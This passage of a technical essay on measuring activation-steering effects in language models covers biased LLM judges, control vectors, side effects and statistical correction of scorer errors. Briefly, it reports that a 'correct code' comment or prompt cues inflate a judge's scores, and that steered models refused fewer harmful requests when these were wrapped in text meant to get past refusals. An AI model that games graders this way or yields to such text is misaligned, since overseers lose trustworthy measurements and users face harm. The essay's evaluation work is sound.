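| None | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| Comment "correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% | 55.4% |
| An extra function that is never used | 77.7% | 67.2% |
| Comment suggesting that the author is a beginner | 79.6% | 71.0% |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5% | 82.5% |

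If 60% of a model's programs are correct, the comment "correct code" alone would raise the measured rate from about 66% to 75%. A steering vector built from confident, polished answers might add reassuring comments by accident, and the judge would then report an improvement in the code. Asking judges to write test cases before scoring didn't remove the problem.

The developer could strip the comments before judging, with only a small loss of accuracy. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, average accuracy was 71.4% with the whole reply, 70.3% with only the code, and 69.3% with the code without comments.

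The wording of the prompt also affects a judge's accuracy. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, left the candidate answers unchanged and added cues to the judge's prompt, such as a hint that one answer was a refined version. Accuracy rose when the cues favoured the right answer and fell when they favoured the wrong one. When a GPT-based judge assessed unit tests, distracting text reduced its accuracy from 77.46% to 62.51%. A developer should therefore use the same prompt for steered and unsteered replies and never tell the judge which are steered.

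Moon and colleagues tested older models, and neither Mahmud nor Farrag varied comments or names in this way. Current judges may be harder to mislead, but their better accuracy on ordinary code doesn't prove it.

### A C++ score without a compiler

In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) steered four models towards answering LeetCode problems in C++, using prompts that didn't mention a programming language. They compared a fixed steering strength with a new method that calculates the strength from the activations at each token. Across its 11 tasks, the study scored replies from 0 to 1 using either GPT-5 mini or exact match, neither of which involves running the code.

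On a scale of 0 to 100, the unsteered models scored 0 or 1 on the LeetCode task. Their average rose to 57.0 with a fixed steering strength and 62.5 with the new method. Occasional scoring errors can't explain a rise this large, so steering clearly made the models produce what the task rewarded. The rise doesn't show that steering improved their programming, because an unsteered model could solve a problem perfectly in Python and still fail a task that requires C++.

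The score also doesn't show that 62.5% of the programs work. With the new method, Llama 3.2 1B scored 54 on LeetCode problems and Llama 3.1 70B, which is about 70 times larger, scored 70. On school maths problems, they scored 28 and 96. The narrower gap on LeetCode suggests that a reply could earn much of the score without solving the problem, perhaps by attempting it in C++.

The 5.5-point difference between the methods is even weaker evidence. The new method was ahead on all four models, but each was tested on only 50 problems. If a judge did the scoring and about two thirds of the programs worked, the whole difference could arise from the judge wrongly rejecting working programs 8 percentage points less often for the new method. Compiling the programs and running them on test cases would show whether the new method produced more working C++ or only code that scored better.

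## Telling the steered change from default habits and general damage

The unsteered models in the C++ experiment scored almost zero. A developer who steers towards short working examples starts from a higher baseline, because models often answer coding questions with code anyway. Any gain over that baseline may come from the general effect of disturbing the model rather than from the specific steering vector.

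### Default rates

Without steering, models show some behaviours much more than others. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) gave two Llama models 171 exam questions and had a judge rate the written reasoning for 14 styles, with 5 as the top score. The unsteered replies averaged 4.9 for "professional" and 1.0 for "humorous". Exam questions suit a formal tone, so steering towards professionalism could add almost nothing.

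Models also follow format rules by accident. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) checked whether four models followed rules such as "no commas" without being told about them. About 10% of the unsteered replies complied, compared with about 30% of the steered ones, so steering added about 20 percentage points. In a similar test, *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found default compliance rates between 6.8% and 11.9%.

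Code blocks are much more common than that in answers to coding questions, though the exact rate is hard to find. Zhong, Zou and Adams (2025), in *Developer-LLM Conversations*, report that 18.4% of 3.2 million real chatbot conversations, on all topics, contain a code block with a language tag. They used these blocks to decide which conversations were about code. A developer who drew test questions from their dataset would therefore mostly get questions that had already been answered with a code block, and the rate of code blocks would be close to 100% before any steering.

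Even if the unsteered model has a high fence rate, steering can still increase the specified behaviour. Many unsteered replies probably resemble reply F, which has correct code after four paragraphs of explanation. Steering could then double the rate of short working examples by removing prose, without adding code to any reply. Reporting the four conditions separately would show this.

### Choosing questions with room for change

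To find suitable questions, the developer can generate perhaps ten unsteered replies to each candidate and keep the questions where at most two replies show the behaviour. "What does `zip` do in Python?" might qualify, because a model may well explain the function even though a two-line example would answer the question. A short example must also be a good answer, which rules out a question about why sets lose the order of a list. Few unsteered replies to that question would show the behaviour, but the user needs an explanation.

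*Where Steering Signals Come From* avoids default habits by asking generic questions unrelated to the target. For instance, it asks a model steered towards emojis to suggest a calming evening habit. This would not work for the coding behaviour, since code would be a bad answer to that question.

After choosing the questions, the developer needs new unsteered replies to compare with the steered ones. Suppose a model shows the behaviour half the time on each of 100 questions. The developer generates one reply per question and keeps the 50 or so questions whose reply lacked the behaviour, so the rate in those replies is 0% by construction. If the developer then applies a vector that has no effect, the model will still show the behaviour about half the time on these questions, an apparent gain of 50 points. New unsteered replies would also have a rate of about 50%, and the gain would disappear.

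A decrease is also hard to detect when the unsteered score is already low. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the average unsteered scores were close to zero on all the models tested. Coding questions would have a similar problem if they were so hard that the model could not write working code with or without steering.

Results on selected questions overstate the benefit in ordinary use. For example, steering might raise the rate of the specified behaviour from 10% to 50% on the selected questions. If these make up a quarter of what users ask and the rate on the other questions doesn't change, the overall gain is 10 percentage points instead of 40. The developer should also report the result on an unselected sample.

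### The same questions in both conditions

If the steered model answers easier questions than the unsteered one, its score may rise for that reason alone. Giving both models the same questions rules this out and lets the developer compare the results question by question. Stolfo and colleagues did this with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose verdict changed between the two conditions. If steering had no effect, gains and losses would be equally likely.

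Two experiments with 100 questions can have the same 10-point gain but provide very different evidence:

| Failure to success | Success to failure | Net gain | Chance of a split this uneven without an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 points | 0.2% |
| 30 | 20 | 10 points | 20% |

Replies also vary from run to run, so some verdicts will change without any steering. Running the unsteered baseline twice shows how many. If 10 successes turn into failures between two unsteered runs, the same number of losses in a steered run is not evidence that steering did harm.

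### What each control rules out

The unsteered baseline is one of five useful controls:

| Control | What the developer does | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | Sets the strength to 0 | The model already behaves this way |
| Plain instruction | Asks for a short working example in the prompt, without a vector | A simple request does as well |
| Random direction | Adds a vector of equal length in a random direction | Any push of this size has the effect |
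| Shuffled labels | Swaps the two examples in about half of the training pairs, then rebuilds the vector at equal length | The procedure has the effect whatever the labels mean |
| Matched disruption | Scales a random direction until it changes the output on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does | General disruption has the effect |

A plain instruction is often the hardest baseline for steering to beat. In the experiment by Stolfo and colleagues, telling the models the format rule produced compliance rates between 60% and 90%, far above the 30% from steering alone. Adding the vector to the instruction noticeably raised compliance further in two of the four models.

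Steering in a random direction can have a large effect. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) steered models that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and compared the chosen vectors with 20 random ones. For the model CheXOne, the chosen vectors scored within or near the range of the random ones. A classifier with a fixed cut-off can appear to improve when any disturbance moves its scores across that cut-off.

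A steering vector can beat a random direction without having a specific effect. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the vector for the target task had a normalized effect of 0.544 in a Qwen model, compared with 0.175 for a random direction, but three non-random comparison directions scored between 0.612 and 0.665. In a Llama model, by contrast, the target vector scored 0.824 and no comparison direction exceeded 0.085.

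Matching the disruption is stricter than matching the length, because a model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities before steering (p) and after it (q):

KL = Σ p·ln(p / q)

The divergence is zero if steering changes nothing. If two tokens each had a probability of 50% and steering moves them to 71% and 29%, the divergence is about 0.1.

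### Real vectors against the controls

In November 2026, Raj compared steering vectors with 20 directions of each of the last three kinds. The experiment covered four models and seven behaviours, with 109 steering settings fixed beforehand. The gain is how much steering changes the average probability of the intended answer to a two-option question.

| Model | Steering vector | Random direction | Shuffled labels | Matched disruption |
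|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.168 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.088 | −0.001 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.163 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.081 | 0.000 | −0.011 | 0.001 |

Across all 109 settings, the average gain from the steering vectors was 0.124 (confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144). The average gain from the controls was close to zero, so neither the size of the push nor general disruption explains the steering vectors' gain.

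An average near zero can hide large effects in individual controls, because some shuffled vectors raise the behaviour and others lower it. Raj also counted how often the steering vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its controls. This happened in about 96% of settings against random directions, but in only 72.5% against shuffled labels. For Llama 3.1, the shuffled-label figure was 53.1%. These percentiles are rough because there were only 20 directions per setting, but they suggest that some shuffled vectors work nearly as well as the real one.

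### SteerCheck and the labelled direction

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, August 2026) explains how this can happen. Suppose every training pair gives the same difference in activations. Swapping a pair reverses the sign of its difference, so the average after shuffling is still a positive or negative multiple of the original vector. Once the developer rescales it to full length, it is either the original vector or its opposite. Half of the supposed controls would then be the real vector.

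Real pairs are less uniform, but some of the similarity remains. The cosine between two vectors measures it, with 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular and −1 for opposite. Luo and colleagues show that the typical spread of the cosines is about

A = √(average of (dᵢ·u)²) / √(average of |dᵢ|²)

Here dᵢ is the difference for pair i, and u is the real vector scaled to length 1. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more pairs does not solve the problem. If every pair for the coding behaviour differs mainly in its code fence, A will be high and the shuffled vectors will be poor controls. The developer can calculate A and the cosines from the stored activations without running the model again.

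The main experiment used a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B and 128 test questions. Luo and colleagues compared it with 960 control directions, all scaled to cause about the same disruption on unrelated prompts:

| Control | Spread of cosines | Cosine of at least 0.5 | Beat the real vector | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0% | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Random, within the eight main dimensions of the activations | 0.338 | 7.8% | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
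| Shuffled labels | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

The threshold was set in advance at 0.01, so the real vector passed the first two comparisons and failed the third. The four shuffled vectors that outperformed it all had cosines with it above 0.80, so they were close to copies of it. The failed test is therefore weak evidence against the real vector, though Luo and colleagues still counted it as a failure.

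The vector also failed a stricter requirement, that even the questions with the weakest response score better with the vector than with the controls. It's unclear how often this part of the test would detect a real effect. A vector for switching from English to French did pass the complete test in two models.

Random directions achieved 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average, and directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real vector achieved 73%. Reversing the real vector reversed the effect. The direction therefore matters, but one that only loosely resembles the real vector can still produce most of the effect. So beating random directions doesn't show that a vector isolates the concept in its label. This analysis covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, and Luo and colleagues planned it only after seeing the results.

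Raj's random directions had almost no effect on average, perhaps partly because that average combines steering towards a behaviour with steering away from it. If a random direction raised the score in both cases, the rise would count as a gain when steering towards the behaviour and a loss when steering away, and the two would cancel. The developer should therefore look at each case separately.

#### Testing a rival explanation

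A steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy may make a model more truthful, or it may make the model contradict users whether or not they are right. To tell which, Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with a user who is wrong and one with a user who is right. They tested two models with two scoring methods. The score for correcting wrong users rose in all four combinations, but the score for agreeing with correct users fell in three of them. If they had tested only with wrong users, all four would have looked like successes.

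The results differed for written replies. According to human raters, steering made DeepSeek-V2-Lite state the correct fact to mistaken users on 11 more of the 64 facts, with no loss when the user was right. For Qwen3-14B, the only model that had passed on one of the scoring methods, the gain was one fact.

### Side effects and the choice of strength

A vector can change the target behaviour and still damage the model. Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer, a tool that adjusts internal features to match a description of the behaviour. It raised the average behaviour score of Llama 8B from 2.78 to 3.34, but accuracy on the exam questions fell from 64% to 46% and coherence fell from 4.6 to 2.2 out of 5. Accuracy was only 32% when they steered towards humour, which the unsteered model never showed. A plain instruction raised the behaviour score only to 2.98 but did not reduce accuracy.

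The damage depends on the steering strength. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. As the strength increased, the behaviour typically became more pronounced, peaked at a low or moderate strength, then faded. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, so the replies had already lost some quality by the time the behaviour peaked.

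Reporting a single strength hides this. Here is a hypothetical sweep for the coding behaviour:

| Strength | Replies with the specified behaviour | Unrelated maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 80% |
| 1 | 52% | 79% |
| 2 | 58% | 66% |
| 3 | 41% | 38% |

A developer who reports only strength 2 gets the highest behaviour score but makes the method look damaging. At strength 1, the method appears to do almost no damage. Comparing two methods at one strength each can favour either, depending on the strengths chosen, so each method needs testing across the full range of strengths. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, which also shows whether reversing the vector reverses the effect.

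A limit on damage protects only the abilities that the developer measures. Raj chose steering strengths that should lower scores by at most 3 percentage points on each of three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. At those strengths, accuracy on school maths problems, which were not among the three, fell by 10.2 points on average. The maths test had only 64 questions, and the fall was clear in just 14 of 56 settings.

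Even the protected abilities need a second test on new questions. Under a stricter limit of 1 point, Raj found 24 usable settings. On new questions, the gain in behaviour persisted in 23 of them, but only 9 still met the limit. With a limit this tight, some of the failures may be due to statistical uncertainty rather than real damage.

### SteerScope's comparison with prompting

The broadest comparison so far is SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026. It has 15 metrics: one for expressing the target concept, 11 for side effects, and three for how well steering transfers to other languages and how much it depends on the training data. They tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma-2. For methods with an adjustable strength, they measured concept expression and side effects across a range of strengths.

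To combine the side effects, they measured each metric's loss relative to the unsteered model on the same examples, divided it by the metric's range and averaged the eleven results with equal weights. On both models, every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a larger combined side effect. A-PSR, the method from *Steer Like the LLM*, expressed the concept more strongly than prompting. On the 9B model it gained 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average loss of 12% of each metric's range.

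Prompting doesn't beat A-PSR outright, then. A developer who needs the strongest possible expression of a concept may still prefer A-PSR and accept the damage. Three methods on the 2B model illustrate the choice, with all changes measured on scales from 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept gain | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
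| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

Weighting the eleven metrics equally is debatable. If a method destroyed fluency completely and changed nothing else, its combined side effect would be 1/11, or 9%, less than A-PSR's 12%. Social bias also gets twice the weight of maths, because it has two metrics and maths has one. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In at least 99.8% of them, no competing method beat prompting on both counts. When a few metrics received most of the weight, that share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

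However, reweighting cannot make up for missing metrics. None of the eleven metrics involves running the model's code, and broken code is the loss that matters most for short working examples. A vector could make the model's functions fail while leaving its general knowledge and fluency intact.

The results are also limited because both models are small and from the same family. Methods that act on a single layer all used layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model but only 48% through the larger. Other layers might have suited some methods better. RealControlBench, which included Qwen and Llama models, also found that prompting did much better on format constraints, so the advantage of prompting is probably not limited to Gemma.

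### Specificity

A steered model should give code when a user asks how to do something in Python, but not when the user asks whether to learn Python or JavaScript first, or says "explain in words why a set loses the order". A prompt can state these exceptions, but a fixed vector added at every token pushes towards code regardless of the question, and only the model's later layers can adjust for that.

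Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three kinds in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (February 2026). General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that steering does not change closely related behaviour that should stay the same. Robust specificity means that steering still does not change that related behaviour when the inputs are of a different kind.

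For the coding behaviour, the tests could look like this:

| Kind | Test | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| General | Maths problems, general knowledge, fluency | No loss |
| Control | Requests for advice and explicit requests to explain | Advice and explanations, as before |
| Robust | The same requests in unfamiliar forms, for example with a long piece of code pasted in | Advice and explanations, as before |

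Goyal and Daumé studied models that refuse harmless requests because the requests sound dangerous. They used five methods to make four models more willing to answer them. The related behaviour to preserve was refusing harmful requests. The training examples included such refusals, so the methods could learn the difference.

Most methods made the models answer more harmless requests, and the models mostly kept their general abilities. On ordinary harmful requests, the safety score, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by between −0.10 and +0.05. When the harmful requests came with text meant to get around the model's refusals, the score fell by 0.05 to 0.30 in all 20 combinations of model and method, which a developer testing only ordinary requests would have missed.

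The result was similar in a second task, where steering made models rely more on information supplied with a question. They still answered well from memory when the prompt supplied no information, but irrelevant or misleading information caused them to make mistakes more often.

One possible reason is that disguised harmful requests produce activations close to those of harmless ones, as Goyal and Daumé found in one model. A vector that encourages answers to harmless requests would then encourage answers to the disguised ones too. Requests to explain a pasted function may likewise produce activations close to those of requests to write one. If so, a vector meant to produce short working examples could pass the tests with plainly worded requests and still make the model rewrite the function when the user wanted to understand it.

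In these tests, the developer should count replies that give code in place of the explanation, rather than all replies with code blocks, because a good explanation may include a line or two of code. If steering raises the rate of short working examples from 30% to 60% on coding questions, but also raises the rate of this failure from 2% to 40% on requests to explain, steering has mainly made the model favour code.

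## Combining the scores and correcting their errors

A marker check, a functional test and a judge can give three different rates for the same steered replies. To report one rate, a developer has to combine their verdicts and then estimate how often the combined verdict is wrong.

### From the six replies to a rule

The table shows the marker and functional results next to the verdict under the specification. The functional test runs the code on the list 3, 1, 3, 2 and accepts code outside a code fence.

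| Reply | Has a fence | Passes the test | Specified behaviour | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | **yes** | Short and correct |
| B | no | no | no | No code |
| C | yes | no | no | The block holds prose |
| D | yes | no | no | Wrong order |
| E | no | yes | **yes** | Short and correct, without a fence |
| F | yes | yes | no | Four paragraphs of explanation |

The fence gives the right verdict on two replies and the test on five. Requiring both is worse than using the test alone, because it wrongly rejects E and still accepts F. The final verdict should therefore ignore the fence and add a check on the explanation:

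1. A program extracts the code, fenced or not, and runs it on tests written for the question. If the code fails, the reply fails.
2. For the remaining replies, a judge answers two questions. Does the code do what the user asked? Does the reply have at most two sentences outside the code?
3. The reply shows the specified behaviour only if both answers are yes.

The program rejects B, C and D, and an accurate judge then rejects F. Running the program first also reduces the number of judge calls, as in RealControlBench.

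The judge's first question, whether the code addresses the user's request, matters when the test is weak. If a user asks for a bar chart, the test may only confirm that the code draws something, so the judge has to detect a pie chart. The question may look redundant when the test is good, since code that passes a good test for removing duplicates must address the request.

Combining scorers also combines their errors. If the test and the judge each accept 95% of the good replies, and their errors are independent, a rule that requires both to accept will pass only about 90%. For bad replies, the error rate depends on which condition they fail. Only the judge can reject F, so a lenient judge will let replies like it through however good the tests are. The developer therefore has to measure the error rates of the whole rule on the kind of replies it will score.

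### Every condition or an average

A developer could instead give each reply the share of the four conditions it meets. D and F would then score 75%, and the six replies would average 58%, although only a third of them show the behaviour. Averaging can also favour the wrong setting. One that produces 100 replies like D scores 75%, while one that produces 70 like A and 30 like B scores 70%. The first never gives the user working code. (With yes/no conditions, AxBench's harmonic mean amounts to requiring all of them.)

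Published results show how much an average can hide. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, scored replies to school maths problems separately for the requested format and for the right answer. They compared their own method, DIRECTER, with others, including PASTA, which makes selected attention heads focus on the instruction. The last two columns below follow from their figures:

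| Method | Right format | Right answer | Average | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.2% | 82.7% | 81.0% | 61.9–79.2% |
| PASTA | 99.2% | 48.1% | 73.7% | 47.3–48.1% |
| PASTA, second variant | 98.9% | 62.7% | 80.8% | 61.6–62.7% |
| DIRECTER | 99.1% | 86.9% | 93.0% | 86.0–86.9% |

The second PASTA variant raised the format score by about 20 points and lowered the share of right answers by 20, so the average of the two barely changed. The share of replies with both the right format and the right answer may have risen by at most 0.8 points or fallen by more than 17. The two separate scores aren't enough to determine which, as with Yan and Yao's rates for correct and secure code.

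The developer should therefore report the share of all replies that meet every condition, then the share that meet each condition individually, for both steered and unsteered replies.

### A judge and a phrase check on the same replies

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) directly compared two ways of scoring refusals. They steered Tülu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with many vectors and strengths. An LLM judge, Gemma-2-27b-it, classed each reply as refusal, compliance, off-topic or gibberish. They also searched the replies for explicit refusal phrases, such as an apology or "I must decline".

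The two scorers agreed on 85.2% of 28,400 replies to benign requests, but the judge classified 46.3% of the replies as refusals and the phrase check classified 34.4%.

#### What kappa measures

Two scorers will agree on some replies by chance. If the judge and the phrase check had given their verdicts independently, at the rates above, they would both have reported a refusal in 0.463 × 0.344 = 15.9% of cases, and both reported none in 0.537 × 0.656 = 35.2%. Chance agreement is the sum, about 51%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that the scorers achieved:

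kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.852 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) = 0.70

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It is most useful when one verdict is rare. Bodin and colleagues compared the judge with a trained classifier on 45,200 replies to harmful requests, and the two agreed in 94.9% of cases. Kappa was 0.74, only slightly higher than in the comparison with 85.2% agreement. The judge found compliance in 10.0% of these replies and the classifier found harm in 11.5%, so chance agreement was about 81%.

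#### Why agreement doesn't show who is right

The published figures for the benign requests imply that only the judge reported a refusal in about 13% of all replies, and only the phrase check did in about 1.5%. If the judge was right every time they differed, the phrase check missed 29% of the refusals. If the phrase check was right every time, the judge wrongly reported a refusal in 20% of the replies that were not refusals. Agreement and kappa are the same in both cases, because swapping the two scorers doesn't change the result of either formula.

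The judge is probably more accurate, since models often refuse without using a stock phrase. But it was also told to count a reply that "deflects" or "moralizes" as a refusal, so it may have included replies that lectured the user and then helped. Part of the gap could come from different definitions of refusal, and people would have to read some of the disputed replies to check.

Even unanimous scorers can be wrong. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites an analysis by Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better. Twelve models judged 1,460 of these contests. When all twelve preferred the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One person's preference isn't a fact like the output of a program, but the judges clearly had tastes in common that many voters didn't share.

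### Correcting a rate for known errors

If people have labelled some of the replies, the developer can correct the rate that a scorer reports. Let p be the true share of good replies, meaning those that show the specified behaviour. Let t be the share of good replies that the scorer accepts (its true-positive rate) and f the share of bad replies that it accepts (its false-positive rate). The earlier formula for a judge's measured rate, here called q, then becomes:

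q = t·p + f·(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. Suppose a scorer accepts 70% of the replies, with t = 0.95 and f = 0.40. The corrected rate is 0.30 / 0.55, or about 55%. To check this, take 1,000 replies of which 545 are good. The scorer accepts about 518 of the good replies and 182 of the 455 bad ones, for a total of about 700, which matches the 70% acceptance rate.

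The correction divides by t − f, so it magnifies any error in q or f. With t − f = 0.55, an error of 2 points in q becomes 3.6 points in the result. If q is below the estimate of f, the result is negative, and Lee and colleagues set it to zero. A scorer with t equal to f accepts good and bad replies equally often, so no formula can recover the true rate from its verdicts. *Catching One in Five* (2026) gives the example of a judge that flagged no faults, whose verdicts cannot be corrected without human labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, therefore recommends reporting t − f and its uncertainty before trusting a corrected rate.

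### Separate error rates with and without steering

Steering changes the replies, which can change how often the scorer is wrong about them. Suppose that 20% of replies are good both with and without steering, and that t is 0.95 in both conditions. Steering makes the bad replies look more convincing, so f rises from 0.10 to 0.50:

- **Unsteered:** q = 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.27
- **Steered:** q = 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.59

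The observed rate rises by 32 points although the behaviour is no more common. Correcting each rate with its own f gives 20% in both conditions. A developer who measured f only on unsteered replies would correct the steered rate to (0.59 − 0.10) / 0.85, or 58%, and report a gain of 38 points. Pooling the labels from both conditions, with an average f of 0.30, would give a gain of 49 points, so both corrections produce a larger error than leaving the rates uncorrected.

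This also happens with real judges. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared successive versions of coding agents on 250 software problems, using three judges and checking their verdicts against executed tests. When Li corrected the newer version's rate with error rates measured on the older one, the error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges also accepted a larger share of the failed solutions from more capable agents, perhaps because those agents' mistakes are harder to see. In Fiedler's tests on biology questions, both judges distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better for one model than for another. Using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction.

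A scorer can have good overall accuracy and still make more errors under one prompt than another. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, then varied the follow-up prompt. An automatic scorer checked whether each reply made an unsupported claim. Its overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.916 out of 1, but its false-positive rate ranged from 1 in 38 under one prompt to 7 in 21 under another. With so few replies, these differences could be chance. A larger check on matched replies gave firmer evidence. For one pair of prompts, the scorer's labels gave a difference of 9.3 points, while the reference labels gave 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The reference labels came from another language model, so the true difference remains uncertain.

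### Estimating the rate and the errors together

The formula treats t and f as known, although they usually come from a small labelled sample. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate all three quantities at once. They apply the method to a model's failure rate, but the mathematics is the same for a behaviour:

1. People label a small random sample of replies, and the judge rates the same replies. The judge alone rates a much larger sample.
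2. The labelled sample gives a range of plausible values for t and another for f. If the judge accepted 20 of 50 bad replies, for example, the range for f runs from about 33% to 48%. (These are 75% credible intervals.)
3. A program searches for the values of p, t and f that make all the labels most probable, while keeping t and f inside their ranges.

Let p be the probability that people would accept a reply, t the probability that the judge accepts a reply people would accept, and f the probability that it accepts one they would reject. A reply that both people and the judge rated and accepted then has probability p·t. A reply that only the judge rated, and accepted, has probability p·t + (1 − p)·f. The program adds up the logarithm of each reply's probability and finds the values of p, t and f that maximise the sum. The human labels therefore give direct evidence about p as well as about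 the judge.

The method assumes that the human labels are correct, that both samples are random samples of the same model's replies, and that t and f are the same in both. The ranges should also contain the true values. If they don't, the estimate is biased, and more ratings from the judge won't remove the bias. In a steering experiment, the developer has to run the whole procedure separately for the steered and unsteered replies.

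The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the strongest alternatives. A version that estimates separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence lowered it by up to about 30%. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels. This is useful, but it doesn't remove the need for a well-chosen sample.

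A simpler alternative is prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the judge's average error in the labelled sample from its overall rate. If the judge accepts 70% of all replies, and in the labelled sample it accepts 68% where people accept 53%, the estimate is 70 − 15 = 55%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples. But it needs a labelled sample with the same share of good replies as the rest. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen formula still works when that share differs, as long as t and f stay the same.

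### A hand-labelled check sample

All these methods depend on who labels the replies and which replies they see. The developer should sample from replies it did not use when choosing the steering settings, and include both the steered and unsteered replies to each question. The labellers should see the replies in random order, without the scorer's verdict or any sign of which replies are steered. They also need the four conditions in writing and a way to run the code, or they could miss the wrong order in reply D, as a judge might. Two people should label part of the sample independently, because their disagreements show how uncertain the labels are.

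Most errors are likely to be in replies on which the fence, the test and the judge disagree, but a random sample may contain few of these. The developer can label extra disputed replies but must then weight the results by group size. Suppose the scorers agree on 900 of 1,000 steered replies and disagree on 100. People label 50 from each group and find 1 wrong verdict among the agreed replies and 20 among the disputed ones. The estimated number of errors is 900 × 1/50 + 100 × 20/50 = 58, or 5.8% of all replies. Without weights, the error rate would appear to be 21%. In Crayton's study, the scorer's precision under a neutral prompt was 67% in a sample chosen for difficulty and 96% in a balanced one.

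The final rate also needs an interval that accounts for the scorer's errors. The standard errors that Bodin and colleagues report, for instance, reflect the choice of prompts but not the judge's mistakes. One way to include both is the bootstrap used in *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models. It repeatedly resamples the scored replies and the labelled sample with replacement, recalculating the corrected rate each time. The middle 95% of these rates form the interval.

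#### How many labels are enough

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²·t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²

Here n is the number of replies the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good replies in the labelled sample. To estimate the steered rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the developer needs a variance of at most (0.05 / 1.96)², or about 0.00065.

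If the earlier scorer, with q = 0.70, t = 0.95, f = 0.40 and p = 0.545, scores 10,000 replies and there are m labels of each kind, the bracket equals 0.000021 + 0.0637/m and the divisor is 0.3025. Solving for m gives 363, or 726 labels in total. If the developer ignored the scorer and had people label a random sample, the variance would be p(1 − p) divided by the number of labels, and 381 labels would be enough.

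| Method | Labels needed for ±5 points |
|---|---|
| People only | 381 |
| Scorer with f = 40%, corrected | 726 |
| Scorer with f = 5%, corrected | 96 |

Correcting the poor scorer thus takes nearly twice as much labelling as not using a scorer, while a scorer with a false-positive rate of 5% cuts the labelling by three quarters. The figure of 96 is rough, because a sample that small would contain only about five of the scorer's errors. Each condition needs its own labels. If both rates are accurate to within 5 points, the gain is accurate only to within about 7.

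Too few labels make a correction useless even if the scorer is good. Crayton used 48 labelled replies per prompt to correct a measured difference of 11.3 points. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Comparing the reference labels directly on 300 matched pairs of replies gave 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. Detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 20% and 30% would take about 292 bad replies per condition. With one or two hundred labels, the developer will usually learn more by comparing the labelled steered and unsteered replies directly. In Li's study, adding the judge's verdicts to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the interval for such a comparison by only 5%.
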